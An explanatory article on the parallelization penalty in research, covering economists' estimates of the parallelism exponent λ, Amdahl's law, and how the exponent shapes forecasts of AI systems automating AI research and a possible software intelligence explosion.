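# How much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel on safety or capabilities

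## What is lost when researchers work at the same time

The parallelization penalty is the output that a research field loses when its researchers work side by side instead of one after another. Economists have modelled it for human science since the 1990s. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a laboratory whose AI systems can do research could run thousands or even millions of copies of one model at once. A thousand copies would work less than a thousand times as fast as one, because they would repeat each other's work, put effort into coordination, and have to wait for each other's results at some steps.

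The size of the loss matters particularly for capabilities research and alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Alignment research, the main part of AI safety research, tries to make those systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Some researchers argue that alignment work is harder to divide into independent pieces than capabilities work, and testing that argument requires a way to describe the loss.

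The loss arises because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A firm that builds a second, identical chip factory gets twice as many chips, but it doesn't need a second chip design. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry, and Charles Jones (2004) builds a theory of growth on it in *Growth and Ideas*. Nonrivalry also makes discovering the same design twice nearly worthless. Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second set of researchers, unlike a second set of factories, is not guaranteed to add any output, because they may write the same paper again.

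### The research production function

A research production function is an equation that gives the rate of progress in a field from the research effort put in and the progress already made. A common form is:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which means productivity for a whole economy and, for AI software, roughly the useful work that an algorithm gets out of a given amount of computing. The left-hand side is a proportional rate, measured in per cent a year. S (for "scientists") is the number of researchers working at that moment, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

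The parallelism exponent λ converts the number of simultaneous researchers into their combined effect. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the field's speed, while at λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The difficulty exponent β measures how fast further proportional progress gets harder as the field advances. At β = 1, a field that has doubled its technology gets half the growth rate from the same researchers. Jones compares the difficulty to a pond with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Earlier discoveries can also make later ones easier, and β is the net of the two effects. If β is between 0 and 1, past work makes researchers more productive, but not by enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.

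The ratio λ/β, written r and known as the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research input. For growth to stay steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how AI could speed up technology in general, uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy. That makes r about 0.31, so a workforce that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 1.25% a year.

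Both λ and β describe diminishing returns, but only λ describes the loss from crowding. One researcher who works alone for a thousand years faces rising difficulty (β) but loses nothing to crowding. A thousand researchers who work for one year face the same rising difficulty, but together they do only as much work as the lone researcher does in 1,000^λ years, which is about 16 years if λ = 0.4.

The equation is based on growth models that Jones built in the 1990s. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that many models predicted effects of scale on growth that did not appear in the record of industrialized countries, and he modified one of them to fit that record. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) call the case of λ below 1, where the loss occurs, the "stepping on toes effect". They were studying whether an economy spends too much on research.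 The effect pushes toward overspending because a firm that joins a crowded search counts its own chance of the prize and ignores how far it lowers everyone else's productivity.

The use of the term "parallelization penalty" has since changed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a model of AI research, uses it for λ itself. This can mislead readers, because a low λ means a large penalty.

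### Three sources of loss

**Duplicated effort.** If two AI agents each spend a day looking for settings that make a training run cheaper, and both find the same one, the laboratory has paid for two days of work and received one day's result. Jones and Williams distinguish accidental duplication, such as two researchers independently finding the same improvement in inkjet printing, from deliberate duplication, such as firms racing to patent a faster chip. Races should mostly disappear within one laboratory, because one owner directs all the AI copies. Accidental duplication could be more common than among people. Trammell points out that copies of one model share their biases, and suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human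 ones.

**Coordination overhead** is the effort of dividing work, sharing results, resolving conflicts and combining outputs. Suppose ten agents each improve a different part of one training program. Each change works on its own, but two of them conflict, and an eleventh agent spends a day finding out why. The number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 499,500 among a thousand. AI copies have an advantage over people here. Trammell notes that new instances can start with identical weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He therefore expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research from humans, but he expects the problem to return as the number of copies keeps growing.

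Some steps need the result of the step before, and the length of the longest such chain, called **serial depth**, sets a minimum time. Suppose an agent trains a small model for a week to learn whether a method works, and needs the result to choose the next run. Four rounds take four weeks, however many agents are available. Trammell gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find changes, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

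No laboratory could have enough chips to avoid waiting for results by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, and so 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Just storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results.

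Reducing one of the three losses tends to increase another. A manager who gives every agent a separate direction reduces duplication but adds overhead. A laboratory that starts ten follow-up experiments before the first result is in saves a week but wastes nine of the ten. The exponent λ combines the three losses into one number, so two fields with the same λ may lose work for quite different reasons, and a tool that merges code well could help one much more than the other.

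λ may not be a fixed number even within one field. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, expect a sudden doubling of research within a year to cause more duplication than a gradual one, and they mention the possibility of a λ above 1, if researchers benefit enough from one another's presence. They add a loss peculiar to people: a field that expands quickly has to hire the less talented. Identical copies would not have that problem, which is one reason to be careful with estimates of λ from human research. A sudden expansion, on the other hand, is exactly what automated research would bring.

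### More copies, faster copies, more able copies

A lab can use a gain in computing power or efficiency to run more copies of the same model, run each copy faster, or run a more capable model. λ applies directly only to the number of copies.

The penalty for working in parallel does not apply to serial speed, the pace at which one AI researcher works compared with a human. If every copy thinks ten times as fast and its experiments also run ten times as fast, a year of research takes a tenth of a year, so progress is ten times as fast at any value of λ. With λ = 0.4, a hundred copies at human speed make about 6 times the progress of one human researcher, ten copies at ten times human speed make about 25 times, and one copy at a hundred times human speed makes 100 times, although the total labour is the same in all three cases.

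The condition about experiments matters a lot because faster thought does not shorten a training run. If waiting for runs takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the project's speed.

It is harder to make up for lower ability by adding copies, and for some tasks no number of copies is enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as the standard growth model implies.

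Tadepalli's alternative treats research as a set of complementary tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output per unit of computing on them. Running more copies raises output only on the tasks AI can do, and humans remain the bottleneck on the rest. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses for calibration, an AI that can do half of the tasks raises total research effort to at most about six times what humans achieve alone, however many copies run. Tadepalli then applies λ to account separately for the loss from duplication.

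Forecasts often combine these inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures "AI research effort" as an equivalent number of human researchers. In its baseline, which is based on trends in early 2025, that number grows at least 25-fold a year, assuming developers put every gain into running more copies. Under that assumption, the penalty applies in full. With 25 times the copies, research goes 3.6 times as fast at λ = 0.4 and 11 times as fast at λ = 0.75. The paper describes the all-copies assumption as conservative, since fewer and smarter models would often achieve more.

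### How the formula matters at large numbers

Small differences in λ have large effects when there are many researchers. At λ = 0.2, a thousand researchers working in parallel make progress about 4 times as fast as one. At 0.4 they are about 16 times as fast, and at 0.7 about 126 times. Each doubling of the workforce increases the speed by 15%, 32% or 62% respectively, however large the workforce already is. This constant percentage follows from assuming a power law, and research may not follow one.

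Computer engineers have long used a different formula for the same problem, Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/N)

Suppose a job takes one worker, whether a processor or a researcher, one year, and a share p of the work is indivisible. With N workers, the indivisible part still takes p years and the rest takes (1 − p)/N years, so the speedup is 1/(p + (1 − p)/N). As N grows, the time for the divisible part approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/p. If p is 5%, no number of workers can make the job go more than 20 times as fast.

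Amdahl's law comes from a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in the computing jobs of his day were housekeeping that seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but were highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so parallel processing could reach at most five to seven times the sequential speed. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. This is an argument for making AI researchers faster rather than running more copies of them.

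The two formulas can agree closely over one range and part completely over another:

| Researchers at once | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | Amdahl's law, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 25 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 16 | 126 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 251 | 15,849 | 20 |

At a thousand researchers, a power law with λ = 0.4 and Amdahl's law with p = 5% give similar speedups, 16 and 20. At a million, they give 251 and 20. Extrapolating from a small group can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose a field follows Amdahl's law with p = 5%, and someone estimates λ by measuring how much faster the field moves when a few researchers are added to the first ten. They would get about 0.66. Extrapolating from ten researchers to a million with that exponent gives a speedup of around 13,000, when the true figure is 20.

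A weakness of Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed job. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a 2007 comment printed with a reissue of Amdahl's paper, noted that larger problems have a smaller sequential share, so many processors can work on them efficiently. A laboratory with a million agents would likewise attempt more than it does with ten. This helps if the progress the laboratory wants is the sum of many separate improvements, because a larger workforce can pursue more of them. If that progress depends on one long chain of results, extra projects do not shorten the chain.

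Other formulas fall between these two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tries one in which researchers take up the most divisible tasks first, so each added researcher has less to do and progress rises with the logarithm of S. If the effective λ starts at 0.75, multiplying research effort by ten million speeds up progress about 13 times under this formula, compared with about 178,000 times under a power law with an exponent of 0.75. Other models cap the amount of useful parallel work and let the cap rise as tools improve.

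Abundant AI labour would not speed up every field equally, which matters when comparing capabilities and alignment research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects mathematics and computer science to gain more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments. A difference in λ between fields would have a similar effect. If, for illustration, λ were 0.7 for capabilities research and 0.4 for alignment research, a thousand extra copies in each field would speed up capabilities about eight times as much as alignment. With a million copies in each, the speed-up for capabilities would be 63 times as large.

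## Statistical estimates from human research

Economists have estimated λ for human research since at least the 1980s, usually by comparing how much countries, regions or firms invest in research with how much new knowledge they produce. The estimates vary enormously. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the published estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a thousand researchers make progress only about four times as fast as one.

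### How economists measure the crowding loss

A typical study collects, for each country and year, the number of new patents, the amount of research and the stock of earlier patents. The economists then take logarithms, which turns the power law into a straight line:

log(new patents) = constant + λ · log(research) + θ · log(earlier patents) + error

λ is now a slope, so an ordinary regression can estimate it. Economists call it an elasticity, the percentage by which new patents rise when research rises by 1% and the stock of earlier patents stays the same.

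The results depend heavily on the data and the method. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent that run from 0.10 to 0.85. With an exponent of 0.10, a thousand researchers are twice as fast as one, and with 0.85 they are 355 times as fast. Samuel Kortum's studies of American patents gave values between 0.12 and 0.3, and a study of the United States and Germany gave 0.10 to 0.48. Michael Porter and Scott Stern got values from 0.20 to 0.85 for the rich countries of the OECD, depending on how they modelled the spread of knowledge between countries.

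A meta-analysis of such a spread usually begins with a weighted average, in which more precise estimates count for more, and then checks for publication bias. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a noisy study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. If the noisiest studies also report the largest effects, many small estimates have probably gone unpublished and the simple average is too high. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of this bias. It is common in economics, where meta-analyses typically reduce effect sizes by 45% to 60% (Gechert et al., 2024).

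The last step is the meta-regression, in which each data point is one published estimate of λ. The explanatory variables describe how the estimate was obtained, such as which countries were studied and how research was counted. The regression shows how far the estimates shift with each choice. This is useful because Sequeira and Neves draw on a mix of studies covering individual firms, European regions, OECD members and East Asian economies.

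Sequeira and Neves found higher values of λ in studies that measured research by labour. A likely reason is that spending also reflects salaries. Suppose a field doubles its spending and the extra demand for researchers raises pay by 20%. The field then has only 1.67 times as many researchers. If the true λ is 0.6, an economist who uses spending will estimate 0.44, mistaking the pay rise for crowding. Counting researchers avoids this error.

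The estimates also rose when economists used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects discoveries only by changing the amount of research, such as a tax credit that a government introduces for unrelated reasons. The economist uses only the variation in research that comes from the instrument. One benefit is that this removes the bias caused by errors in recorded research effort, as long as the instrument is unrelated to those errors. If half of the variation in recorded effort is error, an ordinary regression gives only half of the true slope, so a true λ of 0.4 shows up as 0.2. In the meta-analysis, estimates were also lower in studies that used a country's population to measure its research resources. Population is a very rough measure of research, so the same kind of error may explain this result too.

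Both patterns suggest that an average of 0.2 overstates the loss from crowding. Other errors make λ look too high, which understates the loss. A firm that doubles its research may win patents that a rival would otherwise have won, so comparing firms can show a large gain even if the industry's total hardly changes. λ also looks too high if a crowded field produces more patents but each is less valuable.

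Patents cause a further difficulty because governments change the rules for granting them. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that such a change can alter the number of patents even if research stays the same. This is a problem whether economists use patents to measure research input or output. When patents measure input, a legal change makes technology look insensitive to research, which leads to very low estimates of λ.

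### The choice to set λ at 1

The best-known work on research productivity is a study by Bloom and colleagues of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Its main results assume λ = 1 rather than estimating it. The study compares the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, with the amount of research behind it. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by almost half. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

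If λ is 1, rising difficulty must explain all of that fall. For the US economy this gives β = 3.1, so each 1% of technological progress makes the next 1% about 3.1% harder to achieve.

They left out λ mainly because they had already accounted for one source of diminishing returns. They divided research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could hire. If a growing field takes on less talented people, they earn less and so add less to the total. They also noted that economists had reached no consensus on λ, and that a lower value would change the size of the decline in research productivity but not its direction. They checked their main results at λ = 0.75, and described halving the growth rate of research effort as an extreme adjustment.

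The meta-analytic average requires a much larger adjustment. At λ = 0.2, the growth rate of effective research falls by four-fifths. Their qualitative finding still holds, but research productivity declines by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 41, and β falls from 3.1 to about 1.0. At λ = 0.75, the same arithmetic gives a β of about 2.4, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this pair of values.

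The same record of slowing returns can be explained mostly by problems getting harder or largely by too many researchers working in parallel. Only in the second case would a laboratory gain much by running a few fast copies of an AI researcher instead of many slow ones.

Jones and Williams also needed a value of λ for their study of research spending. In one of their calculations, a λ higher than 0.2 was low enough to produce overspending when the benefits from earlier discoveries were large. A government that accepted their model and the average of 0.2 would have a reason to tax research, which most governments subsidize.

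### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

Better data of the same kind would not distinguish λ from β, because the two have the same effect on a field that grows steadily. Computer chips are a clear example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

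In the research production function, the growth rate of technology equals α · S^λ · A^(−β). If the growth rate stays at 35% and α doesn't change, then S^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant too. Technology A grows by 35% a year, so A^(−β) shrinks by β × 35% a year. Research effort S grows by 6.8% a year, so S^λ grows by λ × 6.8% a year. The two changes have to cancel:

λ × 6.8% = β × 35%

λ/β = 35/6.8 ≈ 5.1

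This ratio is r, the returns to research, and it is all we can estimate from the history of chips. The record fits a λ of 1 with a β of 0.19, but it also fits a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.078, or a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.039. All three pairs imply the same progress over the past four decades, but they imply very different results if the industry suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers. Progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast with the first pair, 16 times as fast with the second, and 4 times as fast with the third.

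Anyone who builds a model of AI progress therefore has to take λ from another source. For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the ratio of λ to the difficulty exponent as the quantity with the most reliable estimates, and takes a value of 1.25 for software from work by Erdil and colleagues. It then assumes λ = 0.4 and divides by 1.25 to get a difficulty exponent of 0.32. The λ of 0.14 that it uses elsewhere in the same appendix to set the model's scale would have given 0.11, and the software data fit either choice.

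To separate the two exponents, economists need research effort to depart sharply from its trend. Suppose a government doubled the number of chip researchers within a year. Technology would have had little time to advance, so β would hardly matter, and economists could estimate λ from the change in growth. Growth would rise from 35% to 70% a year if λ is 1, to 46% if λ is 0.4, and to 40% if λ is 0.2. If the number of researchers then stayed at its new level, growth would gradually slow as the remaining improvements became harder, and economists could estimate β from how quickly it slowed.

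The jump must also have causes unrelated to the field's prospects. Many chip research programmes treat the two-year doubling as a target, so firms spend more when progress gets harder. An economist who ignored this would see research rise 18-fold with no change in growth, and might conclude that λ is close to zero. In other cases, λ can be overestimated. A breakthrough makes a field more productive and also attracts money and people, so the new researchers get credit for progress that the breakthrough made possible. Changes in research effort caused by tax law, immigration rules or military budgets are closer to an experiment. Even then, research can take years to produce results, and by that time the level of technology has changed too.

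### Problems with measuring inputs and outputs

Real data rarely come close to this ideal. Erdil and colleagues tried several methods on US productivity, computer chess and other kinds of software. The simplest divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research, which gives r if growth has been steady. The more elaborate ones treat progress as a random process with a trend, small fluctuations and occasional jumps, and estimate λ and β as the values that make the observed history most likely.

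They set a low bar for any measure of research effort. A model that includes it should fit the data significantly better than a model with λ = 0, in which research effort has no effect. They report that often no measure passes. The histories are too short and noisy to show the effect of research, so this doesn't imply that research is useless. But if the histories can't rule out a λ of zero, they can't be expected to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4.

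Erdil and colleagues study Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measure its progress between 2013 and 2024 by how much less computing it needs to play equally well, which is a cleaner measure of output than most fields have. The input is harder to define, because it is unclear whether to count only the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base. The computing power that developers use for experiments may also have contributed to progress. The record also includes an unusually large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks.

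The choice of input matters just as much for chips. Bloom and colleagues get their 18-fold rise in research effort from a broad set of companies. The rise is 8-fold when they count only research closely related to semiconductors, which gives an r of about 7.3, and 347-fold for Intel alone, which gives about 2.6. The estimate of this ratio can therefore vary nearly threefold depending on whose research is counted, even though steady growth is supposed to reveal it.

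Research output is also uncertain for the economy as a whole. Economists calculate total factor productivity as a remainder, so it depends on everything else in their model. Erdil and colleagues give the example of attributing part of past growth to a better allocation of workers and capital, which leaves less growth for new ideas to explain and lowers the estimated returns to research.

Patent studies and productivity studies also disagree about β. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* includes estimates of θ, the exponent on existing knowledge, ranging from 0.02 to 1.44. Patent regressions model the number of new ideas rather than the percentage growth of the stock, so β equals 1 − θ and ranges from −0.44 to 0.98. A negative β would mean that progress gets easier as a field advances. All these values are far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for productivity. The gap is less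 surprising given that patents and percentage points of productivity are different units, but it means that a λ from one kind of study doesn't belong in an equation with a β from the other.

### The figure of 0.4 and studies of software teams

People who discuss AI timelines online often use λ = 0.4 as a pessimistic value. One of them said he picked it because it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and that he believed it came from studies of software engineering. He named no study, and no study of software teams is known to have found this exponent. The number should be treated as a convention until someone finds such a study.

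The conventional value of 0.4 isn't unreasonable, since it is close to Porter and Stern's simplest estimates for OECD countries, which range from 0.39 to 0.48. However, those estimates are based on national patent counts, not data on programmers. Sequeira and Neves found an average half as large as 0.4, which implies a greater loss from working in parallel.

A real software study would also be hard to apply to a large number of AI copies. Another forum participant guessed that a programming team's output grows with the logarithm of its size, because a project can be divided into only so many independent tasks. Under that rule, the measured exponent λ would be 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the team size, which is 0.40 for a team of twelve and 0.14 for a team of a thousand. An exponent of 0.4, measured correctly in ordinary software teams, could therefore badly overstate what a thousand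 programmers would achieve.

A team working on one program also differs from a research field. Its members have to fit their changes into the same code and deliver one product, while a field contains many projects that barely affect each other. If several independent groups attack a problem that needs a single breakthrough, each extra group adds its own chance of success. An exponent measured on teams would probably describe a group of agents sharing one codebase better than a whole laboratory.

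### From human researchers to AI copies

Even a perfect estimate of λ for human research would need adjustment to apply to copies of an AI model, because human estimates often include the effects of hiring, which copies don't require. The pay rise in the earlier example made a true λ of 0.6 look like 0.44. Hiring less talented researchers has a similar effect. If a field doubles its headcount with newcomers who are only 60% as productive as the existing researchers, its effective workforce grows by 60%, and a true λ of 0.6 looks like 0.41.

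Neither effect reduces the output of identical copies. A rush to buy chips could raise the price of running copies, so a laboratory could afford fewer of them, but a given number would still achieve as much. All else equal, λ for copies should therefore be higher than an estimate based on spending on human research.

The size of the correction depends on how the human estimate was made. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, which should already remove most of the hiring effects, although Erdil and colleagues cite an argument that this may not fully account for weaker recruits. Raising a wage-adjusted estimate of λ again because copies are identical would count the same correction twice.

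Economy-wide estimates also include the waste from patent races, most of which would disappear within one laboratory. Competing laboratories could still race each other, and they might well run similar AI researchers on similar problems.

Bloom and colleagues expect a sudden expansion of research to cause more duplication than a gradual one, which would lower λ. The 23-fold rise in US research effort took about seventy years. In the baseline of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows by slightly more than that in a single year, which is faster than any expansion in the US record.

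The similarity of copies to each other is another reason to expect a lower λ, and the effect could be large. If a field has 1,000 equally promising ideas and each researcher tests one at random, a hundred researchers will test about 95 different ideas and a thousand will test about 632. Multiplying the workforce by ten multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.82. If the researchers are instead copies with the same tastes, who only think of the same 100 ideas, a hundred will test about 63 of them and a thousand will test all 100. The same tenfold increase then multiplies the number of ideas tested by only 1.6, a λ of about 0.20, and further copies add nothing.

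These figures are illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how similar the ideas of real AI systems are. But the example shows that similarity alone could cancel the whole advantage copies gain from equal talent and stable pay. A manager could prevent the repeated tests by giving each copy a different idea from the list, but the 900 ideas that no copy thinks of would still go untested unless the manager found them elsewhere.

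## Forecasting models with a fixed penalty

Several groups of forecasters have modelled what happens once AI systems do AI research. In their models, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. The parallelism exponent λ sets how much the extra researchers add. Most of the models keep λ fixed whether the laboratory runs a thousand copies or a billion. Trammell objects that this implies enough researchers could advance technology arbitrarily fast.

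Forecasting models use penalties from about 0.1 to 0.7. The choice greatly affects how fast progress goes, but often doesn't affect whether it accelerates.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of copies the laboratory can run, so the number of researchers S grows in proportion to the level of technology A. Putting A in place of S in the research production function gives:

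growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the extra copies raise its growth rate and the rising difficulty lowers it. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, making progress 15% faster. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and progress is 7% slower after each doubling.

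Eth and Davidson explain the condition with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is Forethought's name for AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Infinitely many doublings would then take only eight months in total, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite, though real software would reach physical limits first.

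The toy model has no crowding, because two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. With λ = 0.6, two researchers would write about 1.5 papers a month, and the second doubling would take 1.98 months instead of 1.5, so the acceleration would almost disappear. The size of the penalty would decide between an explosion and a fizzle if we knew, independently of the penalty, how many papers each doubling needs, but nobody does.

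### What changes when r comes from history

Nobody does know that. A steadily growing field reveals only the ratio of λ to β, as the history of chips showed, so a forecaster who lowers λ has to lower β in the same proportion to keep matching the record. The exponent in the feedback equation then becomes:

λ − β = λ · (1 − 1/r)

Whether this is positive or negative depends only on r. A lower λ brings it closer to zero, which makes any acceleration gentler but can't turn it into a slowdown.

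In the toy explosion, r is 1.71. If that figure came from historical data and the true λ is 0.6, the number of papers needed for each doubling must grow by 28% from one doubling to the next instead of 50%. Each doubling then takes 84% as long as the last instead of 75%, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 12.6 months instead of eight. At λ = 0.2, reaching that point takes about three years.

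When r is below 1, a lower λ also makes progress slow down more gradually. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in 300 days. They leave out the stepping on toes effect here. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the same improvement would take about 221 days. The harsher penalty shortens the total only because the example fixes the length of the first doubling. A laboratory with a lower λ would get less out of its first wave of copies, so its first doubling would take longer.

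λ matters most in this first jump. If automation suddenly multiplies the number of researchers by N, progress immediately becomes N^λ times as fast, whatever the historical value of r. The table below assumes that software used to double every six months and that a laboratory suddenly has 30 times as many researchers. It ignores the limits set by computing power. The last two columns give the time for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

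| λ | First doubling | Ten doublings, r kept at 1.4 | Ten doublings, β kept at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 days | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 47 days | 11 months | 21 months |
| 0.2 | 92 days | 26 months | 92 months |

Progress accelerates in all three rows if r is kept at 1.4, but only in the first if β is kept at 0.5. So two people can lower λ from 0.7 to 0.4 in the same model and disagree about whether there is an explosion, because one held r fixed and the other held β fixed.

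There is an exception to the rule that λ cancels. It cancels fully only if the research input that λ applies to was the only input that grew in the past, and AI laboratories have been adding chips as well as people. One set of rough figures from an online discussion has software improving 3.5-fold a year while computing power grows fourfold and the research workforce doubles. Computing power has a weight of 0.4 in research and labour a weight of 0.6. If λ applies only to labour, matching this record requires:

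β · ln 3.5 = 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.6 · λ · ln 2

Once the number of chips stops growing, the returns to extra copies, r, are 0.6 · λ/β. This gives 0.62 if λ is 0.7 and 0.42 if λ is 0.4. A harsher penalty lowers r here because more of past progress is attributed to growing computing power. If better software made each researcher faster instead of adding copies, λ wouldn't apply to the gain, and r would be 0.89 using β from the λ = 0.7 case.

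### From 0.7 to 0.6 in Davidson's models

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, set λ at 0.7. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more computing power AI would need to go from performing 20% of them to all of them.

The model's forecasts have since changed a lot for reasons unrelated to λ. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and other forecasters, the model originally predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

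Eth and Davidson estimated r directly, without using a value for λ, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Their best evidence is the research institute Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Comparing this with the growth in the number of researchers gave a median r of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

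Human researchers produced all of this progress while working in parallel, so the estimates already include whatever they lost to crowding. Eth and Davidson then made two upward adjustments, each of which could be as large as a doubling, for improvements made after a model's main training and for gains in what AI can do at all. This gave a range of 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 because past progress may have depended on growing computing power. Unlike the original ratios, which are measurements, the adjustments are judgments, and they are large enough to move r across the threshold of 1 in either direction.

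Davidson and Houlden include λ again in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They give labour and experimental computing power equal weight in research and use λ = 0.6. Doubling the number of AI researchers therefore multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(0.6 × 0.5), or 1.23. Their median r is 1.2, which implies that β is 0.25.

They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Total research labour rises 900-fold, and their formula gives the two changes very different effects:

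- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 2.8 times the speed
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5 times the speed

Together these make progress about 15 times as fast. The speedup would be 11 times with λ = 0.4 and 7.7 times with λ = 0.2. It isn't very sensitive to λ because most of it comes from faster thought, which crowding doesn't reduce. If the laboratory put the whole 900-fold increase into more copies, progress would be 7.7 times as fast at λ = 0.6 and only twice as fast at λ = 0.2.

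The figure of 15 is one of several that Davidson and Houlden considered. When they converted surveys of AI researchers into speed-ups of software progress, they got 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, and said this erred on the conservative side.

They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They drew r from 0.4 to 3.6 and the combined exponent (λ times labour's weight) from 0.15 to 0.6. If labour's weight is 0.5, that covers every λ from 0.3 to 1.2. In about 57% of the runs, at least three years' worth of recent AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years' worth did.

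Davidson and Houlden drew r and λ independently, so about 58% of runs begin with r above 1 at any value of λ. They defend this by arguing that the evidence concerns the ratio, so a high draw for λ should imply a high β. They also drew the first jump independently, which is harder to defend because their own formula makes the jump depend partly on λ. As a result, a run with a severe penalty is as likely to start with a 30-fold speed-up as a run with no penalty. The separate draws are part of the reason they call the penalty less important than their other three inputs.

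In the simulation, λ still controls how sharply the pace of progress changes. If r is 2.5 and λ is 0.6, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles. If λ is 0.4, it has to double about eight times.

### Counting greater ability as extra copies

A software improvement can make AI researchers better at their work as well as reduce the compute they need. Davidson and Houlden handle both with one variable by expressing gains in ability as an equivalent increase in the number of copies. If an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software.

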